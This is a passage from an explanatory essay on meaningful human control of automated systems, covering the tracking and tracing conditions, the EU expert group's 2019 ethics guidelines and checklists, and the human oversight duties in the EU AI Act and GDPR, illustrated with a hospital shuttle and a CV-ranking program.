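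The rule's weakness, as John's story shows, is that a more distal reason is not necessarily a better one. A bad law is more distal than a driver's wish to spare a pedestrian, so the rule would favour the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as one possible policy, and they say that others could give more weight to individual freedom. Their scale orders the reasons, but someone still has to choose among them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea of distal reasons to AI agents.

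Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking is a property of the whole system, including its people, roads and rules, so the car itself need not understand any reasons, such as a duty to rescue. A speed limiter serves the legislator's purpose without representing it. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

### Four properties, tested on a hiring system

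*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. One of its test cases is a system for selecting job applicants. Applicants record answers to set questions, and a model uses their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation.

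The designers should first define a "moral operational design domain". Car makers already define an operational design domain, which specifies the roads and weather in which their automation works. The moral version adds what the system ought to do, which can differ from what it is able to do, just as a hammer can be used as a weapon but should not be. The employer in the hiring example has specified only a pass mark, but the moral version would have to include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves, and state where the two conflict.

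People and machine also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. The difficulty here is defining competence. The model learned its definition from evaluations of existing staff, and an applicant may have a very different idea of what teamwork involves. If managers have tended to give cheerful employees good reviews, the model may be giving higher scores for smiling, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. A tester could check whether an equally able applicant who smiled less would receive the same score.

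A further property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The employer has ample authority, since it chooses the pass mark and decides whom to hire. But without explanations, a manager cannot tell whether the system has wrongly rejected someone, so a manager who merely signs the list lacks the ability to use that authority.

Finally, the system's actions must be explicitly linked to the people responsible for them. Whoever makes a morally significant decision, such as setting the pass mark, should be aware of their responsibility at the time. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to trace one applicant's rejection back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may require more than the 2018 account did. It is probably the easiest property to add to the hiring system,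 because much of it is record-keeping.

They argue that a system that completely lacks even one of these properties is not under meaningful human control. The hiring system has no explicit moral domain, so it fails no matter how accurate its scores are. Each property is a matter of degree, and they do not say how much of it is enough, so a less clear-cut case would be hard to judge. Having all four properties does not guarantee control.

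### What engineers would check

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a procedure for any autonomous system. For a dual-mode car, engineers would begin by drawing a map with the car, its driver and any remote supervisor at the centre. The next layer would contain the road and its other users, followed by the manufacturer and driver trainers, with regulators, government and society at the outer edge.

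Engineers next consider those closest to the car, asking who can directly control it, how capable each is, and how each will learn with experience. For people further away, they ask who can change the car or the driver's role, and by what realistic means, such as a software update or compulsory training.

To establish tracing, they follow the chain of control from each person to the car and check whether that person has the necessary knowledge and ability, which a licence might certify. They also look for a backup in case a link fails. Calvert adds this redundancy requirement because existing theory lacked it. Applied to the 2016 car, it would have meant asking what happens when the driver does not respond to a warning.

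In the last step, tracking, engineers identify whose reasons the car should serve, where those people take part in the design, and how to evaluate the car once it is in use. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because engineers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. The procedure specifies whom to consult and which connections to inspect, but sets no thresholds. It also assumes that drivers become more capable of control as they gain experience, although they can learn to stop paying attention when a car seldom fails.

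### Whose reasons, and of what kind

The 2018 account requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They could be those of the driver, the designer or the legislature. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage therefore has it under meaningful human control, since it responds to the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, arguing that control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it, and that the commander is culpable because the attack was deliberate. They are more specific about ordinary traffic, where they say an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them.

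Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the word "reasons" ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts, usually understood as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative reason to take one if it is not going to rain. Veluwenkamp thinks Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are mistaken to describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

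The argument goes back to Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons all the time but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, which is why we say the addict lacks control. If an account of control over machines is to share that theory's appeal, it must require machines to track normative reasons too. The difference matters in practice because a car that tracks a driver's mistaken belief that the road is clear will drive into any obstacle there.

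This correction creates a new problem. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. On this view, if preventing injuries is a reason for the operator, it is also a reason for the designer and the regulator. A car's responsiveness to that reason is then no evidence of which of them controls it, so tracking cannot help identify who is responsible.

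Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would mean rejecting many widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then need a justification other than the theory of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible and tracking concerns only whether the system responds to good reasons and to the facts.

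That seems the best of the three, though it changes the verdict on the unlawful commander. The weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so it is no longer under meaningful human control, but the commander remains responsible through tracing. This fits the ordinary judgment that the commander is guilty and the weapon unacceptable. The drawback is that someone can now be responsible for an attack without meaningful human control over the weapon, whereas the 2018 account was meant to keep responsibility and control together.

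Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that people who make things with generative AI often do not know what they want until they see what the system produces, so there may be no settled reason for it to track. Cao proposes that people must be able to form and revise their reasons as they work, reflect on them, and reject the direction the system suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already required a system to accommodate changes in a person's reasons. Cao's addition matters more when the system itself causes the change, because a program that shapes its users' preferences and then satisfies them would otherwise pass the test easily.

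### Whether anyone can measure it

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel that could push back. In each of eight automated trips, the car overtook slower traffic and at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so that only the driver could prevent a collision. On half the trips, driver and car both applied force to the wheel. On the other half, the car yielded completely as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force. After each trip, the drivers rated statements based on the four properties, for example that the car had understood their intentions.

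The more the driver and the car pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the drivers felt that the car had understood them. Steering wheel measurements can therefore indicate something about tracking, at least as the driver experiences it. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Even with a larger sample, the ratings would only measure how much control people feel they have, and a driver may feel perfectly understood by a car that has failed to detect a motorcyclist.

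Tracing is harder to measure. Lucas Suryana, a co-author of the experiment, concludes in a doctoral thesis that driving data can capture aspects of tracking but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone (Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*). An alert driver and a lucky one may turn the wheel at the same moment, so a researcher has to ask them whether they understood the car and felt responsible for it. Suryana also contends that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a smooth and reassuring ride may weaken the moral awareness that tracing requires.

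### When nobody understands the model

The learning machines that worried Matthias also seem to threaten tracing. If nobody understands a model, its actions may not be traceable to anyone.

The 2018 wording partly answers this, because it requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, which is less than understanding its inner workings. Doctors responsibly prescribe drugs whose effects they know from trials, even when nobody is sure how the drugs work. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) similarly adapts tracing to research. It requires that scientists be able to trace how a method works from the perspective of their own discipline, so what counts as sufficient understanding can differ between a physicist and a programmer.

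But people can be wrong about capabilities too. Anyone who judged the wolf classifier by its test results would have wrongly thought they understood what it could do. Knowing a learned model's capabilities means knowing how it behaves when circumstances change, and no set of tests covers every circumstance on an open road.

Another possible reply is that a company that releases a model knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour is like a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, and can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. This helps close the gap that Matthias described, since it identifies someone to blame. It does not establish control, because nobody has grounds for confidence that an unpredictable system tracks their reasons. For that, the company would have to restrict the model to conditions in which someone does understand its behaviour, as with the car that is safe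 only where cyclists have their own lane. Such restrictions are much harder to specify for an AI agent.

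## What the EU expert group said in 2019

Van den Hoven, who devised the tracking and tracing conditions with Santoni de Sio, also helped to bring meaningful human control into European policy. The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) took the idea from the debate on weapons and applied it to AI in general. It came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel of academics that has advised the President of the European Commission since 1991. Van den Hoven was the statement's sole rapporteur, the member responsible for the text, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), a separate body that the Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the better-known guidelines of 2019.

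### From weapons to AI in general

The European Group on Ethics saw broad consensus in the debates on weapons and self-driving cars that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. It thought the issue extended beyond those debates, partly because the software in an autonomous weapon is not very different from the software in many civilian systems. It also argued that human dignity requires people to be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern human beings. On this view, an employer or a public authority may not sort people automatically, as a factory sorts parts, even if the technology works.

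The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout because it reserved autonomy for beings that can choose their own rules and goals. It concluded that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine, whether responsibility means paying damages, giving an account or deserving blame. This does not guarantee that a human is responsible, so it leaves the responsibility gap open. The group also asked whether people would be there only to absorb liability, as moral "crumple zones", named after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest.

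According to the statement, people must be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a machine. Systems must also be transparent and predictable so that people can intervene when they think it morally necessary. The group criticised the popular debate about whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident for neglecting the earlier design decisions that led to the accident. The group did not define meaningful human control, but wrote that attention now needed to turn to what the term means.

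### Fifty-two experts and a short deadline

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the expert group worked. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote the article in her own name. She reports that the 2018 statement was the group's first theoretical input, and that a representative of the European Group on Ethics presented it at the opening meeting.

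The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members from 28 countries. The Commission deliberately mixed philosophers, lawyers and engineers with people from companies and civil society. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ends with a list of 51 names. More than twenty of those listed came from companies, investment firms or business associations, including Google, IBM, Airbus and Bayer. Fewer than ten came from organisations for consumers, workers, disabled people or digital rights.

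The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and policy recommendations for EU institutions and member states. The first draft of the guidelines was due within about six months and the final version three months after that. Smuha says many people, including members of the group, criticised this timetable.

The resulting Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) are not legally binding. Expert groups have no power to make law, and this one was explicitly asked for voluntary guidance that would supplement existing legal duties. On 8 April 2019, the day the Guidelines appeared, the Commission adopted a communication that supported their main requirements and encouraged organisations to implement them, but did not give them legal force.

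### The passage on human oversight

In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group says that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It derives seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first requirement is "human agency and oversight". The others are technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Some of these support oversight. For example, robustness includes having a fallback plan, and transparency includes telling people what the system can and cannot do.

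The group describes three ways to organise oversight:

- **Human in the loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene during the system's design cycle, and they monitor its operation.
- **Human in command:** people can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, leave some decisions to staff, or ensure that someone can override it.

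In defining human in the loop, the group remarked that intervening in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It then set a rule for all systems that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be.

Under this rule, work done before a system acts can partly make up for weak supervision while it acts. But if a company cuts its team of supervisors from ten to one, the rule requires more testing without specifying how much more. The company can also argue that other things are not equal, because its latest version is safer than the one that ten people supervised.

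Under the usual definition of human on the loop, a person can step in while the machine is running. The expert group's definition requires only that people can intervene during design and monitor the system during operation. Read literally, it would cover a system that an engineer once adjusted and a colleague now watches but cannot stop. The group probably did not intend this, since its checklist includes a question about a stop button.

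### The three modes applied to a hospital shuttle

The driverless hospital shuttle could operate under any of the three modes. To keep a person in the loop, it would have to let the attendant intervene in each of its decisions. If the shuttle corrects its steering several times a second, nobody can review each correction. It would also be undesirable for the shuttle to block an ambulance while waiting for the attendant to answer a prompt.

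The hospital could define decisions more broadly and ask the attendant to approve each departure. The shuttle would then make every decision between two stops on its own, including the decision to reverse towards a child. The expert group does not say how much activity counts as one decision cycle. The same difficulty arises in the weapons debate over what counts as one attack.

With a person on the loop, the hospital's safety staff could have the manufacturer lower the shuttle's top speed and prevent it from reversing near the children's clinic during the design stage. An attendant would then watch the camera feeds during operation. These design changes may protect children better than the monitoring, because they work even when the attendant is looking at another screen.

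The hospital's managers are in command, so they can keep the shuttle off the road when it snows, run it only at night or withdraw it. They also have to consider effects other than accidents, such as whether wheelchair users can still get around the site. The European Group on Ethics had asked for something close to this when it wrote of choosing whether, when and how to delegate. Managers cannot save a child once the shuttle is reversing, but they can find out beforehand that the attendant's office has no window or camera feed.

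A hospital could combine all three modes. The Guidelines allow this and do not make any particular mode compulsory.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The expert group published its draft on 18 December 2018. The draft had ten requirements, and the one on oversight was called "Governance of AI Autonomy". It did not contain the three modes, but it required more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy, other things being equal.

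A footnote in the draft distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, programmers build a model of the task into the code, and the system only reacts to inputs. At the highest, the system works from its own model of the world and has to understand rules and conventions. The footnote assigns responsibility to the developer at the two lowest levels but does not state who is responsible at the other three. It says that data drive the system's behaviour from the third level on, so responsibility becomes unclear roughly where Matthias had located the responsibility gap.

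Basing the rule on oversight instead of autonomy changes which systems need the most testing. A bank's program for blocking suspicious payments may follow fixed rules and have little autonomy, yet it can stop someone's rent payment before any employee sees the case. The program would need relatively little testing under the draft and much more under the final text. The reverse is true of an AI agent that plans a week of laboratory experiments but waits for a scientist's approval before each one.

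The final rule is more relevant to control because it concerns what people can do. But it depends on an honest estimate of how much oversight they can exercise. If the hospital counts its attendant as an effective overseer, it can justify testing the shuttle less, even though the attendant cannot see the road. The draft's rule was less open to this mistake because a machine's degree of autonomy does not depend on whether anyone is watching it properly.

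The draft also said that users, particularly at work, should be allowed to deviate from a decision the system had chosen or recommended. The final text lists the ability to override a decision as something that people in command may choose to provide. For example, a nurse who thinks a program has put the wrong patient first could have cited the draft against a manager who insisted on following the program, but the final definition of human in command lets the manager decide whether nurses may deviate from it.

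### The passage on weapons

The draft used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its section on lethal autonomous weapons. It said these weapons can select and attack individual targets without such control, and that people must remain responsible for all casualties. It also suggested the weapons could reduce collateral damage. Members had not agreed on this part of the draft, which covered several controversial uses of AI, and asked the public for comments.

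The final Guidelines still list autonomous weapons as a critical concern. They warn of an arms race and of military settings in which people give up almost all control. They also support the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position. However, the passage no longer contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or the remark about collateral damage.

For AI in general, the expert group used the term "human oversight" rather than "meaningful human control". An organisation can show that it has oversight by pointing to an arrangement, such as an attendant with a button, but to show that its control is meaningful, it would have to explain how the attendant could prevent harm.

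### Two versions of the checklist

The last chapter of the Guidelines turns the requirements into questions for organisations that build or use AI. The 2019 version asks them to describe the level of human control, say who the "human in control" is, and specify when and with what tools that person can intervene. For systems that learn or act autonomously, it also asks how the organisation would notice that something was going wrong, whether there is a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely, and whether that procedure ends the whole process, ends part of it or hands control to a person. For AI in the workplace, it asks about safeguards against overconfidence and overreliance.

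The question about the stopping procedure is useful because stopping is not always safe. A shuttle that halts on a busy junction may cause an accident. The question about the person in control is also useful because a hospital that had to write down when its attendant would intervene might have noticed that the attendant had no way of knowing when to.

The group had doubts about publishing the checklist before anyone had tested it, so it persuaded the Commission to run a trial in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group also received feedback from fifty in-depth interviews with companies, and it presented the revised list in July 2020.

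*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's revised text, keeps the three modes but drops the remark that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. Organisations now tick boxes to show whether a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees the system, choosing as many as apply, and no longer have to say who is in control. The list still includes the stop button but omits the question about what happens after someone presses it.

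Other changes improve the list. It now includes a question on whether the people who exercise oversight have been specifically trained for it. The question about overreliance now covers all end users, not only those at work. Organisations must also consider whether the system could cause their workforce to lose skills, and what to do when it produces a result with a low confidence score.

On balance, the 2020 list has more on preparing people for oversight and less on identifying them, which weakens tracing. The December 2018 draft came closer to securing tracing because it included questions about who is accountable if things go wrong and whether the skills and knowledge are present to take on the responsibility.

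### What the overseer has to understand

These documents do address understanding. The Guidelines require organisations to tell people about a system's capabilities and limitations. The 2020 list adds that workers should understand how the system operates and what it cannot do. One of its questions is whether the organisation continuously surveys users about whether they understand the system's decisions.

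Most of this is general knowledge that a person can acquire before a shift. An overseer also has to know what is happening at the moment and what will happen next. The attendant may have learned in training that the shuttle sometimes misses small obstacles behind it, and still not know that a child is standing there. A survey would not reveal this problem either, because users can report whether past decisions made sense to them, but their answers do not show whether they would recognise a dangerous decision in time to stop it.

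The oversight questions in the 2020 list do not cover how many systems one person supervises, how long that person can stay attentive or how quickly they must react. They also do not cover trials in which the system fails and the organisation records whether the overseer notices. The list puts its question about lost skills under the impact on work and does not explicitly link it to oversight, although an overseer who can no longer do a task is poorly placed to notice mistakes in it.

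The hospital could therefore train the attendant, install the button, tick "human-on-the-loop" and still have nobody who can protect the child. One question, about mechanisms for detecting and responding to adverse effects, might expose the problem. But a hospital could answer it by pointing to the shuttle's own sensors, which failed.

### The critics and Smuha's defence

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, criticized the Guidelines as soon as they appeared. In a piece reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. He dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. His main complaint was that the group had given up its "red lines", non-negotiable limits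 that would have ruled out autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, any AI that people can no longer understand and control.

The December draft already used the milder heading "critical concerns". The change matters for human control because a red line would forbid the use of a system that nobody can control, whereas the group's rule on oversight allows its use with more testing and stricter governance. Under the Guidelines, an organisation should still not go ahead with a system in its current form if it can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting principles, but the organisation makes that judgment itself.

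AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft, mentions complaints that business interests dominated the expert group and that it had too little time to deliberate, with 14 working groups meeting in parallel. The membership list only partly supports the first complaint, because people from business were the largest bloc outside the universities but not a majority.

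Smuha replies that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could also have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, and even Metzinger signed. This is a good answer to the charge that companies dictated the text, but a weaker one to the complaint about red lines, because a group that seeks consensus tends to drop whatever some members strongly oppose. The rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, so companies had no formal veto.

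Another accusation was "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles in place of regulation to avoid binding rules. Smuha answers that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics of their status were blaming the wrong people. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that in June 2019 the same experts published policy recommendations urging the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Events have largely supported her on this point, since the EU's AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

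The Guidelines are also vague. The Next Web (2022) complained that the safety requirement is "fluff" without a definition of "safe", and that developers can measure accuracy against arbitrary benchmarks that mean little outside the laboratory. It proposed a minimum standard that would count a model as neither safe nor reliable if it is less accurate on tasks involving minorities. A comparable standard for oversight might require the attendant to stop the shuttle in time in nineteen of twenty staged emergencies.

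Smuha's account suggests why the group set no such figures. The Guidelines apply to all AI systems, and the group thought that no single way of putting them into practice would suit every context. A standard for stopping a shuttle, for example, would be useless for a program that ranks job applicants. In its December draft, the group had promised separate checklists for medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement, which could have included more specific standards. The group ran out of time to test its list on such cases before April 2019. The 2020 version is also a general list, and organisations may select the questions they consider relevant.

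## How the EU AI Act turned the guidance into legal duties

The expert group's 2020 checklist was voluntary. The EU's AI Act of June 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps to decide who gets a loan. The provider, usually the developer, puts the system on the market and must make sure that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, uses the system and must appoint the people who oversee it. Once these duties apply, authorities will be able to fine a large company that breaches them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

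### What the Act took from the Guidelines

The Act acknowledges the Guidelines in a recital, one of the non-binding paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, human agency and oversight means that AI systems serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. The recital calls the expert group's seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles". It says that developers should build them into AI models "when possible" and that they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

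The binding rule is Article 14, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The article contains none of the group's three modes.

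Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The expert group's rule let extra testing make up for weak oversight. Article 14 does not, so a provider that has tested its system thoroughly must still ensure that people can oversee it.

The Act also bans some practices, including social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. It does not generally ban AI that people can no longer understand and control.

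### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. These requirements come close to the first two of Endsley's levels of situational understanding. The list omits the third, projection, although an overseer who notices an anomaly only after the harm has occurred can do little about it.

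They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily. This is a modest standard, since a person may know about the tendency and still give in to it when busy.

The provider must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 beside an applicant's name could mean that the applicant outranked 80 per cent of the others, or that the program estimates an 80 per cent chance of success in the job. A recruiter who confuses the two may reject a good candidate in a strong field.

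Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The final Guidelines left this to managers, whereas the Act requires the system to allow it, though only for the people assigned to oversee it. Reversing an output does not always undo its effects. For example, a clerk may restore a deleted application after a rejection letter has already led the applicant to accept another job.

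Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For example, stopping a program that screens benefit claims should not leave half the claimants unpaid. The expert group's 2020 checklist had dropped this concern with safe stopping.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. Suppose a camera at an airport matches a traveller to a photograph of someone banned from the airport. The airport may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rest of the article requires only that people be able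 to intervene.

The check could easily become a formality. Two guards who see the same pair of photographs and the same high similarity score may make the same mistake, and the second is likely to be less careful if they know the first has accepted the match. "Separately" suggests that each should judge the match without seeing the other's answer, but the article does not explicitly require this.

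A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. A weaker safeguard remains when police search recorded footage. *Article 26* of the AI Act prohibits them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

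### A CV-sorting program under both articles

One example involves a software company that sells a program for ranking CVs and a supermarket chain that uses it to choose whom to interview. The example leaves out the earlier hiring system's video interviews because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the ban might cover software that scores facial expressions and tone of voice.

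The software company is the provider. If its tests show that the program underrates people who have taken career breaks, it has to tell the chain so that recruiters know what to look for. To help them interpret the ranking, the program could display which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score. To counter automation bias, it could show the score only after the recruiter has read the CV and formed an opinion. Recruiters also need a way to move a rejected applicant back onto the list. If they stop the program, it should hold the remaining applications for a person to read and send no automatic rejections.

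Article 26 requires the chain, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A trainee who knows nothing about recruitment lacks the competence, and an experienced recruiter who needs a director's permission to change the ranking lacks the authority. The chain must also tell applicants that it is using the system, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

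If the chain gives one well-qualified recruiter 900 applications to check in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has 32 seconds for each, without breaks. The Act sets no maximum workload, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An authority could still argue that the recruiter lacks "the necessary support", or that nobody can oversee the program effectively at that speed. The chain would reply that the provider's instructions set no limit. The outcome therefore depends largely on those instructions, and a provider that markets its program as saving staff time has little reason to recommend a slow review.

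### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already restricts what the supermarket chain may do. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

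European data-protection authorities said in guidance revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". Human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained the method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

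The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with a poor score. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation it usually could not give, and the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

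Under the judgment, a decision still counts as automated if the score has in effect settled it, even when a human takes the final step. The supermarket chain's ranking may therefore fall under Article 22 if a recruiter nearly always interviews the top twenty and rejects everyone else. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and the rate of agreement between people and software is an imperfect test. A recruiter may read every CV with care and still agree with the program 98 per cent of the time because the program is good. To tell this recruiter from one who clicks through the list, an investigator would have to look at the cases in which the program was wrong.

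Kevin Baum and Johann Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a human in the loop, whereas an overseer under Article 14 is on the loop. They think good monitoring may protect people better than the human involvement Article 22 seems to require, because the law demands that the oversight be effective. That is plausible for the recruiter with 32 seconds per CV, who might catch more errors by studying a sample of 50 rejections thoroughly. But no human would have decided the cases of applicants outside the sample.

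### Permitting oversight without ensuring it

Critics of the Act object that a provider can comply with Article 14 and still produce a system that nobody oversees well. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The two-person check is an exception, but the objection holds for other high-risk systems. The same paper argues that the clause on automation bias covers the risk that an overseer will trust the system too much, but cannot prevent it.

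Another difficulty, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is that no clear standards exist for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations can take cues from the GDPR. The paper on testing gives less reason for hope, because research suggests that human oversight requirements are particularly hard to put into practice and test.

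Article 14 is only half of the scheme, because Article 26 also places duties on deployers. A deployer that assigns no overseer, or assigns one who has no power to act, breaches Article 26 however well the provider designed the system. Some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for them, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

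This reply answers the charge that the Act permits absent overseers, but not the concern that overseers may be ineffective. Article 26 covers who the overseers are and what support they have, but does not expressly require a deployer to check whether they notice mistakes. The supermarket chain could check this with little effort by adding a few CVs with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiter's list each week. An authority might eventually treat such a check as part of effective oversight, but the Act does not tell deployers to run one.

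### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators said they moved the dates mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

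The delay may last longer for some products. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without complying with Article 14. Frequent updates would make the exemption harder to keep, but the exemption also gives the company a reason to postpone improvements that might count as a significant change.

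The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their employees had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures that support its development. The specific duty to assign competent and trained overseers did not change, as the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR will remain the main EU rule on human involvement in decisions such as hiring and lending. People who suffer physical harm may benefit from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does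 not cover discrimination, so it does not help an applicant whom a program has unfairly rejected.

### The draft standard on oversight

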